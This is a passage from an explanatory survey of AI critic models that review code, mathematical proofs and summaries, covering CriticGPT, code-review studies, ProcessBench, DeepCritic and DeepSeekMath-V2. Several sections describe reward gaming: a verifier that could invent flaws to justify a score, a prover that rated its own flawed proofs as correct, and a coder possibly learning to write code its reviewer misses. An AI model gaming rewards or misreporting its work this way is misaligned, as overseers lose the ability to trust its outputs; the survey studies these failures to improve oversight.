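Some recent benchmarks measure a related quantity, how often a model that reaches the right verdict also names the right flaw. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gave models pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. One described a published experiment, and the other was nearly identical except for a planted flaw. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound proposal in both presentation orders for 77.9% of pairs.

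To check whether some correct choices were lucky guesses, the researchers examined pairs on which a model was right in only one order. The more capable models identified the planted flaw in their explanations for over 86% of these correct choices, compared with 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The format made the flaw easier to name because the model could compare the two versions, and the typical edit changed only 2% of the text.

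*RTLReviewBench* (2026) has no such comparison. Models reviewed descriptions of digital circuits one at a time, and 94% of their 1,309 correct detections named the real defect. The share was lower for weaker reviewers, partly because a model that rejects nearly everything will also reject most of the faulty circuits. In a more extreme case from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers considered 30% to 75% of one weak pairing's correct rejections "lucky" because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

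These figures suggest that capable models can usually explain the flaws they report, but they don't replicate the 2022 measurement. The figures are based on the model's stated verdicts, so they miss flaws that raise its internal estimate of a problem without changing the verdict. A closer replication would record the probability the model assigns to a flaw before it writes any explanation, use that probability to choose between answers, and compare those choices with the ones made by people who had seen the critiques.

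### Flaws that no critique can express

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't address flaws a model can't put into words. They think this may be a core difficulty of alignment, and that the CD gap could remain large even after much work on critics. Closing the gap would be very useful because people would get an understandable explanation for every bad answer the model could detect, although the model still might not explain everything it knows.

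Nobody could tell whether the gap had closed on the hardest tasks, because measuring it requires knowing which answers are good. The researchers suggest a study in which experts would supply the labels for the discriminator, and people with less knowledge or less time would judge the answers with help from a critic trained on feedback from similar people. Any remaining difference would show what the critic had failed to convey. The method works only for flaws that the experts can recognize.

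## Critiques of computer code

Flaws are easier to establish in computer code than in summaries. A programmer can often demonstrate a bug by running the program, so people are less likely to disagree about whether a critique is right. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly for this reason and partly because bugs in model-written code can compromise real systems. OpenAI also planned to have models do alignment research, which would involve a lot of programming.

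Raters also miss many bugs. The contractors who reviewed code for the project reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and look things up in manuals, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did when prompted to review the same code. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

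In the project's main example, someone asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer works out the file's full path and then checks it with this line, reprinted in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024):

`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):`

The function opens the file only if its path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted the line with this check and wrote that users could get around it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". For example, the path /safedir_private/passwords.txt starts with "/safedir" but leads to a different directory, so the function would open the file. A symlink is a file that points to another location, so one inside /safedir could also lead outside it.

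CriticGPT identified a serious flaw but suggested an incomplete correction. It recommended a function called commonpath "or a more robust method". Commonpath would fix the problem with similar names but not the one with symlinks, because it compares paths without following links. CriticGPT also commented on two other parts of the program, objecting in one case that the function opens files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked to write to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these issues.

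### Planting bugs to train a critic

OpenAI trained CriticGPT in much the same way as ChatGPT, except that most of the programs it had to criticize contained planted bugs. The procedure had four steps:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs subtler.
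3. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques and one based on their own description of the bug.
4. The researchers train a reward model on these rankings and use it to train the critic with reinforcement learning.

The planted bug makes the ranking easier because the contractor knows at least one flaw that a good critique should mention. With an unmodified program, the contractor might have to check obscure claims or might overlook the same bug as the critic. Many unmodified programs also have no serious flaw. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, although GPT-4 judged that comparison rather than people.

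The disadvantage of having people plant bugs is that their bugs differ from the ones models produce. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### Thoroughness and false alarms

A critique with more complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks and fabricated flaws. The researchers adjusted this balance with a search that runs after training. They made the critic start each comment by quoting a passage from the program, so that it couldn't stop after one or two comments. At each round it wrote several continuations, and the reward model selected the best two to extend further. From the 28 resulting critiques, the researchers chose the one with the highest value of

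reward model score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique that comments on two passages scores 1.0 and one that comments on five scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Developers can therefore change the bonus to make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole RLHF process for each one.

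People can also remove false alarms. In one experiment, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer fabricated flaws and nitpicks, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. Without a person, no setting of the search balanced comprehensiveness and false alarms as well.

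### What CriticGPT achieved

OpenAI's best-known result is that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases. The paper's abstract compares them with human critiques, while OpenAI's announcement compares them with ChatGPT's. Both descriptions are correct, because a table in the paper's appendix gives 62.8% for the comparison with people and 62.7% for the one with ChatGPT.

In 60.4% of cases, raters also preferred critiques by people with CriticGPT's help to critiques by people working alone. The raters were comparing critiques, so this figure doesn't measure how accurately people judged the code, although the announcement says that people with help "outperform" those without. The figure is also no higher than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone.

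All three percentages are for natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught. Natural bugs were less severe and easier to find than planted bugs. For planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. Neither set includes natural bugs that raters had overlooked.

In one experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked as flawless. Most of the answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

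This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so a larger share of them may have been flawed. Some contractors may also have accepted false critiques. Still, a fourfold difference is large, and CriticGPT was at least useful for choosing which answers to check again.

CriticGPT also provides some evidence against using a discriminator to measure everything a model knows about flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong.

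### Experiments where critiques didn't help

The results were worse when the researchers measured people's decisions directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a hard programming problem would pass its tests. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to find correct ones but gave the critic only one attempt to critique each, which may be why it failed to find the bugs.

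Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, also found little benefit from GPT-4's reviews in a controlled experiment with 29 developers. The developers reviewed small programs with planted flaws, sometimes alone and sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. They found a median of 50% of the flaws in both cases. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of the flaws on average, so developers who started from them found hardly any others. These developers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on and reported more minor issues.

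Starting from an existing review also didn't save developers time. They averaged 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 without, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a third condition, developers given a review that correctly listed every planted flaw usually reported all of the flaws, but they still took 57 minutes on average because they had to check each comment.

GPT-4 had no special training as a critic in this study, and most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain rather than causing it to fail, so the results don't contradict those for CriticGPT. But developers focused on the flagged lines, which is a good reason to follow the paper's advice and show people an automated review only after they have written their own.

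### Reviewing a whole repository

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, but real software has many files, and a change to one can break another. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others review before it becomes part of the project. Most earlier review tools were given only the changed lines and perhaps some of the surrounding code. For their 2025 reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues gave the model access to all of the project's files and let it run code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review helped further.

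The researchers prioritize precision (the share of comments that are correct) over recall (the share of bugs that the reviewer finds). They reason that developers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, and then its recall won't matter. Teams can change this balance with written instructions that range from reporting only the most critical bugs to reporting as many as possible.

### When a comment is worth making

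Trębacz and colleagues express the choice as a formula. The reviewer should make comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The table applies it to three comments. The costs are invented and measured in minutes of developers' time.

| Comment | P(correct) | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
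| Customers may be charged twice | 60% | 240 | 10 | 20 | +126 |
| The same comment as a wild guess | 10% | 240 | 10 | 20 | −4 |
| Spelling mistake in private notes | 95% | 1 | 1 | 5 | −0.3 |

The comment on the spelling mistake is almost certainly right but still not worth making. The comment about double charges is worth making even if it is probably wrong, as long as it isn't a wild guess. The net benefit is positive when

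P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

For the double charges, the threshold is 30/260, or about 12%. If checking takes an hour instead of ten minutes, it rises to 80/260, or about 31%.

In a talk about the system, Trębacz describes several comments on Trębacz's own code that seemed wrong and took an hour of investigation each time to prove right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Both accounts weaken the argument that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody points them out, even for code, where confirming them should be easier than in most fields.

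The formula is also harder to apply than it looks in the table. The reviewer has to estimate its own chance of being right, and the harm from a false alarm includes developers trusting later comments less.

### Critics for training and critics for people

The best threshold is much lower when a critic checks code automatically during training, because nobody has to read its comments. If checking takes no time and a false alarm wastes five minutes instead of 20, the threshold for the double charges falls to 5/245, or about 2%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want the training critic to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is over-sensitive. This critic can also use extra information about what the code is supposed to do, while a reviewer of real projects often has to guess the developer's intent.

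False alarms still do some harm in training, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may write overly cautious code that frustrates users. The researchers therefore treat training the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

Another risk is that the model learns to write code that its reviewer won't criticize. OpenAI's coding model and reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share weaknesses even without such learning. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of these comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. The researchers conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code. This is weak evidence, because the rate covers only comments the reviewer made. It could stay the same even if the reviewer missed most of Codex's subtle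 bugs.

### What a code change proves

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. A code change is better evidence of a useful comment than a thumbs-up because it takes more effort. But authors may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer, especially when Codex can make it for them, and Codex often did. They may also postpone a fix or ignore a correct comment.

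Independent studies have found very different success rates for AI review comments, partly because they define success differently. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers marked discussions of AI comments as resolved on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a code change only if it addressed the comment and was still there when the pull request was merged into the project.

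| Study | What counted as success | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Author changed the code | 52.7% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Discussion marked as resolved | 54.8% (Codex), 67.2% (Cursor), 72.9% (Copilot) | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | Lasting change that addressed the comment | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reviewer's proposed code adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |

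The third row is for reviews of human-written code and leaves out changes that came only after further discussion between people and AI.

Developers can mark a discussion as resolved with one click, without changing any code. They also leave some discussions open after taking the advice, as they had in 114 of the 470 open discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. Copilot's high rate also doesn't show that it is the best reviewer. Only 18% of its resolved comments were about code that didn't work properly, compared with 89% of Codex's. Copilot more often suggested a different approach or better documentation, and developers may find some of that advice easier to accept.

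The stricter measure, adoption, can understate how useful comments are. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. In 28.7% of cases the proposed code was wrong, but in another 24% the developer had used a different fix, so the comment may still have been useful. Human reviewers' suggestions may also be adopted more often partly because developers often need a colleague's approval but can safely ignore a bot.

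A project's decision to accept a pull request is even weaker evidence of the review comments' quality. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) studied pull requests written by AI agents and found that projects accepted 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The researchers attribute the difference partly to noisy AI comments. But people may not bother to review changes they don't want, which would produce the same difference even if the AI's comments were excellent.

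### Bugs that human reviewers missed

None of these rates measures how many bugs a reviewer overlooks. Yang, He and colleagues addressed this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), using 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each known to have introduced a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged and missed the other half, which developers fixed later. AI reviewers then examined the original changes without being told that there was a bug.

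Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model five months earlier. Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends on how they built the test, because human reviewers had by definition caught all of the bugs in the first half and none in the second. Claude Opus 5's 64.2% detection rate on the bugs that human reviewers had missed is more informative.

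The model may have seen some of the fixes during training, since the projects are public. The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two private repositories at a large company. Fewer of the bugs there were visible from the changed lines alone, but this accounted for only a fifth of the drop. The reviewers could run code, as OpenAI recommends, but rarely did. Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns.

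The test also measures only recall. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments on each change, and the researchers didn't count how many were false alarms. The standard instructions were to report only important problems, which may have led the reviewer to discard real bugs too early. Asking it to search more broadly and then rank its findings by severity improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised costs by only 10%. Developers wouldn't have to read more comments, because they could be shown only the first few. Of the known bugs that reviewers found, 89% were already among the top three comments.

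## Step-by-step critiques of mathematical reasoning

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but faulty reasoning can still produce a correct answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid.

Language models often reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training checked each step of solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% for primary-school problems, 18.8% for the competition problems in MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad problems.

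Models trained to reason at length have the same weakness. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to 146 problems with a definite answer. The models got 117 answers right, but experts considered the reasoning sound in only 58 of these cases, and in none of the 13 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The models' errors included guessing a general rule from a few examples and assuming what they were supposed to prove.

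Both models were trained with rewards for right answers, which reinforce a lucky guess as much as a valid argument. Guo and colleagues blame these rewards. That is plausible, but they didn't test a model trained any other way.

### Why the first error matters

A step-level critic goes through a solution in order and reports the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. Steps after the first error are harder to judge. Suppose one step concludes that x = 2 when x is 3, and the next concludes that x² = 4. The second step follows from the first but is false for the problem, so two careful experts could label it differently. Reporting only the first error avoids this ambiguity because every step before it is sound.

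Even so, experts found the first error hard to identify. They hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues had to give them reference solutions. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three experts out of at most five agreed on the first wrong step, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions. The remaining errors are therefore probably clearer than average.

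Some flawed proofs are incomplete but contain no wrong steps. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs, and 24 of the 137 proofs in its evaluation were of this kind. The first error in a proof can also be trivial compared with a later one, so *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) separates local, fixable errors from fatal ones when it grades critics.

### A solution with one wrong step

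One problem in ProcessBench asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The table gives a shortened version of a model's solution, with invented scores like those from a process reward model, which scores each step without explaining the scores.

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Cosine repeats every 360°. | 0.98 |
| 2. 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | 0.97 |
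| 3. cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°). | 0.12 |
| 4. cos(−28°) = cos 28°, so n = 28. | 0.55 |

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that scores below 0.5, which is step 3 in this example. The scores show a rater where to look but don't explain what is wrong.

QwQ-32B-Preview also identified step 3 as wrong, and its critique explains why. It tested the step's rule with θ = 30° and found that cos 150° is −√3/2 while cos 30° is √3/2. The correct rule is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. A rater can confirm the error by checking the two cosines on a calculator, without solving the problem.

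Process reward models need a label for every step in their training data. People can supply the labels, as they did for the PRM800K dataset. A cheaper method is to cut off a solution after a given step, have a model finish it several times, and label the step with the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75.

Zheng and colleagues point out two problems with this method. The label depends on which model finishes the solution, and a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step. In the cosine example, a model that continued from step 3 might correct the mistake, which would make the step look sound.

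### The usual measure

The standard score for step-level critics is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic identifies the first wrong step, and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A critic that approves everything has a = 0% and b = 100%, so it scores zero, although its plain accuracy would be 50% on a test in which half the solutions are sound. A critic that rejects everything also scores zero. With a = 60% and b = 90%, the score is 72%.

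The F1 score in Marro and colleagues' benchmark is a different measure with the same name, and it gives no credit for correct rejections.

The table shows average scores on ProcessBench in December 2024.

| Model | Output | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | scores, trained on automatic labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | scores, trained on human labels | 56.5 |
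| Qwen2.5-72B | critique | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | critique | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | critique | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | critique | 87.9 |

Human labels made a large difference, bringing a small scoring model's performance close to that of a critic ten times its size. The two best critics had been trained to reason at length, which fits the later results from Hard2Verify. But the measure checks only the step number, so a critic can get full marks even if its explanation is bad.

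### How DeepCritic learned to look twice

Weak critics often just repeat a step and call it correct. The researchers behind *DeepCritic* trained a seven-billion-parameter model to examine steps more critically. They started with solutions from PRM800K and had Qwen2.5-72B write the training examples:

1. The model critiques one step at a time, stopping after the first wrong one.
2. It critiques each step again, either with a different method or by looking for mistakes in its own first critique.
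3. The researchers keep the solution only if all the second verdicts match the human labels.
4. The model merges the two critiques of each step into one.

The second critique mainly helped with incorrect steps. In the examples that the researchers kept, the first critique was wrong about 14% of the incorrect steps and 3% of the correct ones, and the second critique fixed all of these errors.

The small model learned to imitate about 4,500 of the resulting critiques, each covering a whole solution. Its average F1 over six sets of problems rose from 34.1 to 54.1, almost the same as the 54.6 of the much larger model that wrote the critiques.

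The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for identifying the first wrong step or correctly finding no error, and 0 otherwise. F1 rose to 67.1 with 40,700 human-labeled solutions and to 63.5 with 14,200 automatically labeled ones, so developers can get most of the improvement from this stage without human labels. The automatic labeling used a stricter version of the method that finishes solutions from each step. In a solution with a wrong answer, a step counted as the first error only if every attempt to finish from that step or any later one failed, and more than half of the attempts from each earlier step succeeded.

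This reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons, and the paper's showcase example illustrates the risk. In it, four consecutive positive even integers, starting with x, add up to a square number y², so 4x + 12 = y². The solution concludes from this that 4 divides both y − 2 and y + 2. The untrained model approved this step, but the trained critic rejected it, arguing that y only has to be even.

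The paper presents the rejection as the better critique, but the critic's reason is wrong because it overlooks that x is even. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3. Since x is even, k must be odd, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. For example, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36 gives y = 6, y − 2 = 4 and y + 2 = 8. A fair critique would have been that the solution doesn't justify its claim. The critic would still have earned the full reward, because it named the step that the paper treats as the error.

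### Why critics favor some solutions

Critics may also be influenced by how familiar a solution looks. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when the text resembles what the model would have written itself. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly equivalent to choosing each token from 7.4 equally likely ones.

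In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three small models solve the same problems and kept the cases where all three gave the same final answer. Half of these answers were right. The models then judged all the solutions. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B as the critic.

| Author of the solutions | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Difference |
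|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B itself | 72.4% | 6.3% | +66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 17.1% | +34.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.3% | 30.8% | +2.5 |

A positive difference means that the critic is too lenient. Qwen was clearly most lenient towards its own solutions, but the other two models were not. Llama treated its own solutions and Qwen's almost identically and was much harsher on Mistral's. Mistral approved nearly everything.

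Perplexity explains more of the pattern than authorship does. When Tian and colleagues sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity, all three critics were more lenient towards groups with lower perplexity. This is a correlation, and easy problems may produce both predictable solutions and lenient verdicts.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy from 64.7% to 74.8% but made Qwen too harsh, so that it rejected 55% of Mistral's correct solutions. This may be partly because the reward for locating an error could be about twice the reward for accepting a correct solution.

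The new version used perplexity weights, which made a verdict count for more in training when it went against the critic's habit, such as rejecting a familiar-looking solution. It also gave right and wrong solutions equal weight overall. Qwen's accuracy rose to 79.8%, and the imbalance fell by half. The perplexity weights alone brought accuracy to 78.5%, which is the best evidence that familiarity was part of the problem. But for Mistral, the whole method improved accuracy by less than half a point over ordinary reinforcement learning.

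### Critiques in the middle of a solution

The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, writes a short critique and a verdict after each step of its own reasoning. It first imitated about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. This taught it the format, but it still approved almost everything.

A model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for critiques detected 57.3% of wrong steps, compared with 31.6% for a version trained without that reward. It accepted fewer of the correct steps (85.1% compared with 93.9%), but its F1 score was higher (67.4 compared with 46.4).

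At these rates, the model would still raise many false alarms. About 19% of the steps were wrong, so in a solution of average length, about 250 steps, it would flag roughly 27 wrong steps and 30 correct ones. The true rates are also uncertain because GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels. The model caught only 42.6% of wrong final answers, a measure that doesn't depend on those labels.

Writing the critiques didn't help the model solve problems. It got 48.4% right with them and 48.5% when told to leave them out. The critiques are therefore useful mainly to a reader, who would have to read hundreds of verdicts in which about half of the reported errors are false alarms.

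### Real and invented issues in proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check. To train the critic in DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

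The critic, which they call a verifier, summarizes the issues it finds and then predicts the score. Its first reward had two parts. The format reward was 1 if the output contained both a summary and a score, and 0 otherwise. The researchers multiplied it by

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A prediction of 0.5 for a proof that experts scored 0 therefore earned 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof is badly flawed, the verifier can predict 0, invent an issue to justify the score, and still earn the full reward. The researchers closed it with a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. Experts graded the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these grades. The verifier's reward became

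R = format × score × meta

The table applies this to three invented analyses of a proof that experts scored 0.

| Analysis | Format | Score | Meta | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fatal error and predicts 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an error and predicts 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds a real gap, calls it minor and predicts 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Because the parts are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for an invented issue. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier provided both these quality grades and the reward, so some of the increase could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly. New grades from experts would have been better evidence.

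The meta-verifier also doesn't search for issues that the verifier left out. An analysis that finds one fatal error and misses two others could still earn the full reward. Finding one fatal error is enough to decide that a proof is invalid, but an author who wants to repair the proof needs to know about all three.

### Labels without experts

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labeling in three steps:

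1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports issues, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no analysis has a confirmed issue, the proof gets 1. Otherwise the researchers discard it or send it to experts.

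Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Three analyses score a proof 0, one scores it 0.5 and four score it 1. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three analyses that scored it 0, the label is 0, even though half of the analyses found nothing wrong.

The procedure assumes that confirming an issue is easier than finding it. It is weakest when it labels a proof 1, because that label means only that no analysis contained a confirmed issue. If the verifier misses the same kind of error every time, the flawed proof enters the training data as perfect, and the verifier learns to keep approving such proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't give a figure.

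### Contest results

The researchers then used the verifier's scores to reward a model that writes proofs. At first this model usually rated its proofs as correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made it assess each proof it wrote, and based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the model described its flaws accurately and nothing if the model rated it perfect.

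For contest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It revised the best proofs using analyses that had found issues, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the results:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit for another |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

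The proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model typically found real flaws in its own proofs, which suggests that it seldom approved a bad proof here. But this took 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision, so a single critique from the same model would be much less reliable.

Grading proofs written in ordinary language remained difficult in 2026. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested how well 20 models grade solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that even the best had considerable room for improvement. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of training data by combining the verdicts of several models with human audits. AdvancedMathBench also uses a meta-verifier, but gives it experts' annotations of the proof and tells it not to grade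 the proof itself, so its judgments depend less on its own mathematical ability.

### When a computer has checked the proof

Many AI-written proofs now come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model could have their own papers verified this way by November 2026. A Lean proof that passes is far stronger evidence than 64 favorable analyses by a language model.

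People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but the natural numbers in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

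In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these, the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. A critic that compared the code with the paper could point out the mismatch, and a person could confirm it by reading the paper's theorem and the formal statement, unless the formal statement relies on thousands of lines of definitions.

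A Lean proof can also establish a theorem without showing that the written proof is right. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it may replace a faulty step with one that works. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written one. Mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its methods therefore still need someone to check it.

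Two proofs released on November 20, 2026 show the difference between the two kinds of checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted the other, Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been checking the draft for months, and it had looked good so far. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the draft was 940 pages long, and within about eight hours several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

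Somebody would have had to translate Masullo's draft into Lean before Lean could check it. Critics could read the draft immediately and refer to particular arguments, but a mathematician still had to check their reports.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between prose and Lean. A model rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks in ordinary language, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A model then checks the blocks one at a time. A reader can follow the result without knowing Lean, though the rewriting could introduce or remove errors, as translating a proof into Lean can.

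Mathematicians also use critics on finished papers. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of which Castillo-Ramirez confirmed. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where the AI identified the theorem and explained which objects its proof described incorrectly. Precision was good, but nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed.

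Many authors now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The post compares 656 papers from before August 2026 with 137 from August and September. The share with a counterexample serious enough to require reworking a central claim fell from 5.95% to 1.46%. AI reviews may well have contributed, but 1.46% is only two papers, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

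## Critiques of summaries, essays and scientific papers

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, but a summary, an essay or a scientific paper has no single right version. Suppose a town council reports that it made local buses free in March 2025. Passenger numbers rose by 30%, car traffic didn't fall, and the scheme costs €2 million a year. A student writes this paragraph about it:

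"In March 2024, the council made the town's buses free. Passenger numbers soon rose by 30%. Other towns should do the same to reduce traffic."

| Critique | Kind | What a reader must do to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The buses became free in 2025. | Fact | Look up the date |
| The paragraph leaves out that car traffic didn't fall. | Coverage | Find this in the report and decide whether the paragraph needs it |
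| The argument is one-sided. | Quality | Decide how balanced such a paragraph should be |

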